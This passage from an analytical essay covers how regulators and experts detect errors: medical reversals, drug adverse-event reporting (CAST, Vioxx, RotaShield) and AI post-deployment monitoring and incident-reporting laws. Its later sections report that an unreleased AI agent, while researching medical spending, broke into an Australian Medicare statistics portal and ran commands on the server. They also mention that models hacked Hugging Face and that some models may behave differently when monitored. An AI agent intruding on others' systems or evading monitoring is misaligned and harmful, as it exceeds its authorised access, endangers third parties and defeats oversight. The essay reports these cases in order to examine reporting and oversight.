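The swine flu case began when 12 soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December 1976, when officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

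The other false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved unnecessary restrictions on a technology. A false alarm need not be a misjudgement, and Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, for example, and nobody could have known that the result would not apply to humans.

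Hansen and Tickner's search can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from a few books and websites that criticized regulation, so the finding that four were real measures how often those critics were right. Calculating how often regulators were wrong would require a count of all precautionary restrictions. The search is still some evidence that false alarms are rare, because people who dislike regulation have a strong reason to publicize its worst mistakes, and they had found few that met the test. But they were likely to pick famous controversies and overlook products that companies had quietly abandoned.

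The proportion of false alarms also depends heavily on how they are defined. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or false alarms, four were false alarms, or one in eight. Another 32 were unresolved. If all of those turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 64 cases would be false alarms, more than half. Very strong evidence of safety is rare, so a case can remain unresolved for decades even if no one finds harm.

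Mobile phones are a good example. The agency had warned about them in 2007, so it was not neutral. In 2024 a systematic review for the World Health Organization found with moderate certainty that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer. Even if later research settles the matter, phones may never count as a false alarm under these rules, because in places where no regulator restricted them they would move to the group of alarms without regulation.

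That group already includes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The claim led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving the claim out makes sense in a study of regulators, but not in a study of whether warnings are correct. But not all 11 alarms in the group were baseless. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

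Hansen and Tickner also had a lot of freedom in deciding what counted as a real risk. They classed acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government programme had found no known harm to most forests. They tested whether a risk existed, not whether the warning exaggerated it. They declined to class nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because of radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. But cost has no bearing on whether people overestimated the danger of radiation.

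The review suggests that false alarms may do less lasting damage because regulators can correct them quickly. The swine flu programme fits this, but food irradiation does not. The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving new uses until the 1980s. The review does not fully estimate how many cases of food poisoning irradiation might have prevented in the meantime.

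A better study would start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. Researchers could list every hazard reported to a regulator in a single year, including those since forgotten, and find out what happened to each over the next thirty years.

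## Clinical trials of treatments doctors already used

Medicine has come closest to counting experts' errors fairly. Doctors adopt many treatments before anyone has tested them rigorously, and researchers later test some of these in randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the treatment. Apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by luck, so if many more patients die in one group, the treatment is almost certainly the reason. Researchers don't know the result when they start a trial, and many trials confirm that doctors were right. Reviewers can therefore count successes as well as failures, whereas a collection of faulty torpedoes or poisonous products includes only failures.

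### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Most don't notice them, but by the 1980s several studies had found that patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, even when compared with patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats. A doctor could record a patient's heartbeat, prescribe one of the drugs, and see on the next recording that the extra beats had gone. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often treated the beats with drugs of this kind.

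The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening disturbances of heart rhythm, and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney writes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that doctors also widely used them to suppress benign extra beats. The manufacturers marketed the drugs vigorously, and their advertisements played down the risk that the drugs themselves would disturb heart rhythm. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

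Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested whether it did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. According to the trial's registry record, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only those who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill) without telling them or their doctors which. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

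On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial within two weeks. In the final count, summarized in Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

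No doctor could have seen this in their own practice. Someone treating 20 such patients for ten months would expect 0.7 deaths without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and the extra death would look like a result of the heart disease. Meanwhile, the recordings kept showing that the drugs were controlling the patients' heart rhythms. Like the physician who spread typhoid with his hands, these doctors got prompt, clear feedback, but not about whether they were harming their patients.

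Doctors seem to have misjudged the drugs mainly because they lacked feedback on their effects. Marketing helped spread the drugs, and *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. But once the deaths had been counted, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors within days to stop using the drugs for all but life-threatening conditions. Many doctors were angry, but according to Maloney, they objected to hearing the news from newspapers and television at the same time as their patients.

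The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had shown no significant excess of deaths in 1989. Investigators stopped that part too in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

Doctors may have become too cautious about flecainide since CAST. Two recent reviews, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that guidelines extended the warning to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial didn't study. Later trials excluded those patients, so little new evidence could appear to test the warning, an example of the hot stove effect across a whole profession. With so little data, the drug's safety for these patients remains uncertain.

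### Proxy measures

Doctors had used the extra beats as a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome people care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. A proxy can predict an outcome without causing it. A scarred heart may produce both extra beats and fatal rhythms, and a drug that suppresses the beats does not repair the scar. The drug may also affect the outcome in another way. Encainide and flecainide change how electrical signals travel through heart muscle, and that change could have triggered the fatal rhythms, though the investigators could not establish exactly how the patients died.

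Proxies can also make a good treatment look bad. Beta-blockers, an older group of heart drugs, weaken the heartbeat at first, so doctors long avoided prescribing them for heart failure. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes their wide use for that condition to unexpected trial results.

Trials of other established treatments have ended much as CAST did. The examples below come from *Uptake of evidence by physicians* (Vu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), *Legacy effect of fibrate add-on therapy in diabetic patients with dyslipidemia*, and *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019).

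| Treatment | Encouraging sign | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Darbepoetin for anaemia in kidney disease | Haemoglobin closer to normal | More strokes, and no fewer deaths |
| Fenofibrate for people with diabetes | Better levels of almost all blood fats | No overall benefit |
| Chemotherapy delivered directly to the liver | More tumours shrank | Median survival of 14.7 months, against 14.8 with ordinary chemotherapy |
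| A machine for chest compressions after cardiac arrest | Steadier compressions than tired paramedics give | 3.1% left hospital with good brain function, against 7.5% after compressions by hand |

Many proxies are sound. Lowering blood pressure, for example, does prevent strokes. But doctors can't tell whether a proxy is sound by watching the proxy alone, however many patients they treat.

### How often established practices fail

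A medical reversal occurs when a trial shows that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than what doctors did before. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) looked for reversals in every original article that a leading journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published from 2001 to 2010. According to HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common*, 363 articles tested an established practice, of which 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

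Herrera-Perez and colleagues, including Prasad, later examined 3,017 randomized trials from three leading general journals. They found 396 reversals, which they report as 13% of all the trials. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they could not have found reversals. Reversals made up 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

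| Review | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

Some of these reversals are much weaker than CAST. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count as a reversal a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, in which women offered screening had a 17% lower death rate from breast cancer. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result was compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the trial neither proved nor ruled out a benefit. The team also checked its list against systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Reviews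 confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109, and the other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed cases would lower the rate from 24% to 13%.

These percentages don't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices don't work. If researchers test 50 of those 100 because they already look doubtful, and only 45 of the 900 that work, then 50 of the 95 tests will end in reversal. The reviewers would report a failure rate of 53% when the true rate is 10%. Editors of leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

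Errors can also stay hidden because a practice that everyone trusts may never be tested in a trial. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of the recommendations in the main US heart guidelines rested on the best grade of evidence, while 48% rested on the lowest. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found few reversals, but suggests that this is partly because most of the specialty's recommendations rest on weak evidence that researchers rarely test. Money may also influence which practices get tested. Industry alone paid for only 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, although it funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials in a similar period. Companies mostly test new products, which would explain much of the gap, but they also have little reason to pay for a trial that could end sales of an old one.

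The reviews also measure only how often doctors overrated treatments in use. They miss treatments that doctors wrongly abandoned, because those are no longer established practices. The figures are still the best available for any expert community. Among the practices that researchers tested, doctors were wrong often enough that long use and professional agreement were poor substitutes for a trial.

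### DES

Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The English chemist Charles Dodds had made it in 1938. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* recounts that Dodds found it could end pregnancies in rats and rabbits, and suggested that it might cause cancer. But two Harvard physicians, George and Olive Smith, believed that pregnancies failed because of too little oestrogen. In the 1940s they reported fewer miscarriages among women who took DES. *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* explains that they had not assigned the women to treatment at random or blinded the study.

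In 1953 William Dieckmann reported a randomized trial in which DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors kept prescribing it, and according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*, about 25,000 pregnant women a year received it between 1960 and 1970. In 1971 doctors linked DES to clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix, in young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant with them. The FDA then acted against its use in pregnancy, but use continued for several more years in Europe.

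*Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* attributes the neglect of the 1953 trial to the wide acceptance of the Smiths' theory, which would make DES a case of doctrinal lock-in. Everyday experience would also have supported the theory. Most pregnancies succeed without treatment, so most women who took DES had a baby, and their doctors could credit the drug. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. The harm did not appear until the daughters were in their teens or twenties, when few doctors would have connected it with a drug the mothers had been prescribed.

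The trial may have had more effect than the story suggests. The United States had about four million births a year in the 1960s, so 25,000 women is less than 1% of pregnancies. Many doctors may have given up DES after 1953, or never used it. The rest kept prescribing it despite proof that it did not work, and stopped only after evidence linked it to cancer.

### How long reversed practices last

Doctors usually use a treatment less after a trial produces unfavorable results. In *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) found 26 studies of what happened when nobody made a special effort to end a practice, and use fell in 23 of them. Use also fell in all 13 studies where somebody did intervene, but nine of those concerned drugs withdrawn from sale, mostly the painkiller Vioxx. These counts include small and large falls alike,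 so they are little help in judging how quickly use fell.

Doctors cut back on some discredited treatments much faster than others. Use of hormone replacement therapy dropped quickly after a large trial found that it did harm. Doctors also responded quickly when later evidence overturned a trial that had favoured caesareans for breech babies, who are positioned to come out bottom or feet first. DeCicca, Isabelle and Malak (2024), in *How do physicians respond to new medical research?*, estimate that caesareans for these births then fell by 15% to 23%, while caesareans in general were becoming more common. Change was much slower for low back pain. *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care* followed five discredited treatments in Dutch hospitals from 1991 to 2018. Use of three of them took 17 to 19 years to fall by about 84%, and use of the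 other two had not fallen that far by 2018.

Belief in a treatment can persist after trials contradict it, just as the habit of using it can. In 1993 two studies suggested that vitamin E protected the heart, and large randomized trials later contradicted them. *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (2007) found that half of the articles citing the original studies in 2005 still took a favourable view. Articles that also cited the main contradicting trial were much less favourable. Some authors who didn't cite that trial may not have known about it, though those who liked vitamin E also had a reason to leave it out. Others knew about it and argued that its patients or doses were different, which could be lock-in or a fair objection.

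#### Money

The best evidence on financial interest comes from knee surgery. In 2002 a trial compared an operation for arthritis of the knee with sham surgery and found no benefit. Howard, David and Hockenberry (2016), in *Selective Hearing*, used records of every such procedure in Florida from 1998 to 2010. Surgeons did fewer operations after the trial, but the number fell less in surgery centres that doctors owned. All these surgeons had access to the same trial, so a difference in feedback is unlikely to explain the gap. However, doctors who buy into a surgery centre may have been keener on operating to begin with.

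*De-adopting Low-Value Care* (Powers, Jain and Shrank, 2020) reports that the rate of the same operation in Florida fell by 12% after the trial, and by another 25% once Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, stopped paying for it. The paper also compares two attempts to stop unnecessary vitamin D tests. The rate of testing rose slightly in the United States after a professional society advised against the tests, but fell by about 90% within a year in Ontario after the public insurer stopped paying for them.

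Powers and Shrank worked for a large health insurer, and Jain for a health plan, so they had an interest in this conclusion. The figures are also weaker evidence of what doctors believe than they seem, because doctors will provide less of a treatment if an insurer stops paying for it, even if it works and they think it does.

#### Habit and professional opinion

Vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a broken vertebra, gives some evidence that professional opinion influences doctors independently of money. Two trials in 2009 found it no better than a sham procedure, but doctors in Florida kept performing it at nearly the same rate. A year later the orthopaedic surgeons' academy advised against it, and the overall rate then fell by about 30%. The rate did not change among interventional radiologists, whose own society had made no such recommendation. Both groups earned fees from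 the procedure, but money could still explain the difference if radiologists depended on those fees more.

Vu and colleagues found that kidney specialists prescribed the anaemia drugs that raised the risk of stroke more than primary care doctors did, but on the whole responded more to the new evidence. If habit were the main obstacle, the doctors who used a treatment most should be the slowest to give it up. However, the pattern was not consistent across both drugs and all types of insurance, and use had been falling since before the trial. Doctors' age and sex did not consistently predict their response either. The specialists may have changed sooner because they were more likely to have read the trial.

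## What reporting systems tell regulators about drugs and AI

The trial that showed encainide and flecainide were deadly needed only about 1,500 patients, because the drugs killed one in 21 of the people who took them. Most new drugs go on sale after trials of a few thousand people, which will usually miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Regulators learn of such harms mainly after release, from doctors, pharmacists and patients who report illnesses they suspect a drug caused. Governments are now setting up similar reporting systems for AI, but they have far fewer records to check the reports against.

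### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. Each of them has a 0.9999 chance of escaping harm. The chance that all of them escape is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the company and the regulator will probably see no cases.

If none of the n people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the risk that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people.

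Even that is optimistic, because the rule assumes that later users resemble the people in the trial, who are often younger and healthier. It also assumes that researchers would recognise a case when they saw one. If the harm is something common, such as a heart attack, they will see cases whether or not the drug causes any, and will need a comparison group to tell whether it does.

Suppose 10 million people take the drug after its release. It makes 1,000 of them ill, and if doctors report 6% of these cases, the regulator receives 60 reports. Whether 60 reports are enough to reveal the harm depends on how common the illness is without the drug. If it normally strikes one person in a million, the regulator would expect about 10 cases, and 60 reports would be alarming. If it normally strikes 1 in 1,000, there will also be 10,000 ordinary cases. If doctors report even 1% of those, the regulator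 will have 160 reports and no way of telling which 60 involve harm from the drug.

Regulators partly get around this by comparing reports about different drugs. If an illness appears in 4% of reports about one drug but 1% of reports about all others, the ratio of four is a reason to investigate. The method is cheap because it doesn't require counting users, but publicity can distort it. A newspaper story linking a drug to heart attacks will prompt doctors to report more heart attacks in people taking it, which raises the ratio even if the drug doesn't cause them.

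### How much goes unreported

The 6% in that example comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of the Drug Safety Research Unit in Britain. They gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by closer monitoring, for example in hospitals or general practices. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, a figure that *Why are there deadly drugs?* also cites. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes under-reporting as being "as high as 94%", but 94% is the median, so half the studies found that rate or higher.

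In the middle half of the studies, the share of cases that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, so the median is unreliable for correcting a count. A regulator with 60 reports should infer about 330 real cases if 82% go unreported, but 3,000 if 98% do.

Severe reactions aren't reliably reported either. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, 4% of which had been reported to the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. The reporting rate seems to depend heavily on where the patient is treated.

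Some adverse drug reactions go unreported because health professionals never suspect them. In a survey of Finnish health professionals, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 of the 132 respondents had never reported a reaction. Of those 55, 78% said they would have reported any reaction they suspected, so by their own account they had never suspected one. Respondents who had reported at least once were more likely to say they had left other suspected reactions unreported. That may be because experience makes reactions easier to recognise, or because some jobs involve many more of them.

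Other reports are lost for mundane reasons. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* asked 210 pharmacists in Ghana why reactions go unreported. About 66% cited a lack of forms and 43% a lack of time. Doubt about whether the drug was responsible came up in 26% of answers, and fear of legal consequences in 25%. Pharmacists also cited a lack of feedback and a lack of incentives, but each less often than a lack of forms.

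Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions. These totals can't show whether drugs became more dangerous, patients took more of them in combination, or doctors reported more reactions.

### Vioxx and RotaShield

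The usefulness of reporting systems to regulators depends heavily on the kind of harm, as two American products of the late 1990s show. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years, nearly four of them after a trial had linked it to heart attacks. The vaccine RotaShield had been in use for less than a year when health officials suspended it based on 15 reports and some preliminary data.

Vioxx went on sale in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Merck hoped it would be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, confirmed that it was. In the same trial, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 4 on the older drug naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx did not harm it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had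 to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin, which does protect the heart, prevents about a third. Merck could fairly answer that with only 24 heart attacks, chance might have exaggerated the difference.

The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a new label that mentioned the finding. Merck never completed a trial designed to settle the question. The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

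The RotaShield vaccine protected babies against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials before its approval in August 1998, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated babies developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. Of about 4,600 babies who did not get the vaccine, 1 developed the condition. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials listed intussusception on the label and watched for it. By early July 1999, the national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases, 11 of them within a week of a dose.

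Those 11 cases were no more than chance would produce. Intussusception affected about 51 in every 100,000 babies a year, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so around 15 babies should have developed it within a week of a dose even if the vaccine didn't cause it. But the officials knew they were hearing about only some of the cases. Early data from Minnesota and a California health insurer also suggested a higher risk. On 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated, and its study in 19 states found the risk was more than twenty times higher than usual between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

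The nature of the harm helps explain why RotaShield was withdrawn first, even though the early evidence against Vioxx was stronger. Intussusception is rare, comes on within days of vaccination and needs urgent hospital care, so a doctor who saw it in a newly vaccinated baby had reason to suspect the vaccine. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. If a drug doubles the risk, it causes half the heart attacks among its users, but doctors can't tell which ones. Reports about Vioxx would therefore have looked like the 160 in the earlier example.

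The officials who judged RotaShield also knew how many doses doctors had given and how often the illness occurred without the vaccine, and they could check other records. They could act alone because doctors follow the CDC's advice on vaccines. The FDA, however, had to negotiate Vioxx's label with its maker, which was earning about $2.5 billion a year from the drug by 2003. Congress didn't give the agency power to order label changes and safety studies until 2007, when it also told the agency to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for harm without waiting for reports.

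Missing feedback explains why doctors did not notice the harm Vioxx was doing. It explains less about Merck and the FDA, which had the trial result. Merck's incentives are the obvious explanation for its conduct, though it may have believed its own theory about naproxen.

RotaShield's risk was real, but its quick suspension probably led to deaths in countries that had no say in the decision. Rotavirus killed few American children but around half a million children a year worldwide, and for many of them a 1 in 10,000 risk would have been well worth taking. After the United States dropped RotaShield, no other country took it up. Two replacements arrived from about 2004 to 2006. Their makers had to rule out a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so each vaccine went through a trial of more than 60,000 babies.

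### Monitoring AI after release

Doctors don't prescribe chatbots, and hospital records don't state which model a patient consulted. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and ran three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 members of an AI consortium that NIST convenes. They then sorted what they had heard and read into six kinds of monitoring.

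| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Little is known about who the users are or what they intend |
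| Security | Attacks and misuse | Some models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organizations do not look for breaches of their own terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The last difficulty also arose with Vioxx. If an AI system makes each of a million users slightly worse at judging medical advice, no user has an incident to report, whereas a doctor who suspects that a drug harmed a patient can at least report the patient, the drug and the date.

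Drug regulators can usually find out how many people took a drug. For AI, the information needed for that count is split among several companies. Developers may sell access to their models to other firms, which build them into applications. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless these firms monitor use and report it. Contracts and privacy law can prevent the firms from doing so. Staff also use AI at work through personal accounts that their employers can't see. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, there may be no one who can count its users.

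Feedback from users has its own bias. One participant expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would answer them. Another complained that people had too little incentive to report incidents. Hearing mostly from unhappy users would make problems look more common than they are, while unreported incidents would make them look rarer. Nobody knows the ratio between these two effects, and anyone judging the technology's effects would need it to correct for selective reporting.

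Participants also disagreed, or at least were unsure, about such basic matters as who should do the monitoring, what to do after detecting an anomaly, and where to report a model that misbehaves, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. Drug regulators answered their versions of these questions decades ago.

The NIST report is a good list of what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how common any of the problems are. The workshop comments are anonymous, come from notes, and reflect who attended. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected them. That seems plausible, though the people NIST invited may have been unusually interested in human factors.

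### Counting AI incidents

Without official reports, most counts of AI incidents are based on news reports. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions from the public, recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans news articles automatically. The monitor counted more than 400 incidents and hazards in January 2026 alone.

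One collection found more in a month than the other found in a year. They use different definitions and search the news differently, and the gap shows how much those choices affect the count. Neither figure is a rate of incidents per use. The Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but if AI use grew faster than that, the number of recorded incidents per use fell. The count could also have risen with no change in harm if journalists became more interested in AI stories. A participant in the NIST workshops said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

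Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments ask companies for the usage data needed to turn incident counts into rates. They would start with simple figures such as the number of users, the volume of requests, and the breakdown of requests by industry. Much of this is already in the companies' usage logs, which researchers also use to study AI's effect on work. With incident counts and usage volumes for the same system and period, a regulator could at least see whether one application goes wrong more often than another.

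The databases are still useful, as single drug reports are, for revealing that a kind of harm exists. One well-documented case is enough for that, but news stories can't show how often the harm happens, no matter how many are collected.

### What the law requires companies to report

Some AI companies now have a legal duty to report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for developers of the most powerful models. All three laws cover incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow it closely but kept a shorter reporting deadline. The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants.

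| Law | Duty applies from | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
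| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In effect, December 2027 | The same kinds of harm | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest cases |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026. Lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies and standards bodies had said they were not ready. European regulators overseeing AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan will therefore depend until December 2027 on complaints, journalists and whatever companies choose to tell them.

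These duties are much narrower than those on drug companies, which must report suspected reactions even when they doubt the drug was responsible. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A threshold that high keeps the number of reports small, but it also excludes almost everything a regulator might learn from before a catastrophe.

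### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was an unreleased internal model that lacked the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact timeline, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then turned to a portal for Medicare statistics. It got the server to run its commands, read some internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

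| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 days. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so it could not report it, and an incident database that relies on the news had nothing to record. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company became aware of the breach after its security team went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review followed an earlier incident in which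 OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because it knew about the incident by then. It eventually emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat unread for a day and a half. Services Australia then took several days to check the report and pass it up. OpenAI conceded in October that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The timeline does not show whether OpenAI delayed because of bad procedures or because it was reluctant to admit what had happened.

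None of the laws in the earlier table would clearly have helped. SB 53 as passed probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent attacked somebody else's server instead of deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face hack had already exposed this gap (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York's law had not taken effect, and the EU's probably did not apply to an unreleased model that had harmed nobody in Europe.

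If the breach had counted, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 57 days after the event, and California's on 27 August. The report would have gone to American state officials, who would have had to think of telling the Australian government. A deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting, and a company that never searches its records never has anything to report. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to require companies to search their records.

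Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plan for a regulator that could penalise companies if they failed to notify it rapidly or refused independent checks of their models. The third recommendation of the review behind the plan is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date, yet the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats mandatory reporting as settled.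 The recommendation does cover misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### The case against heavy reporting

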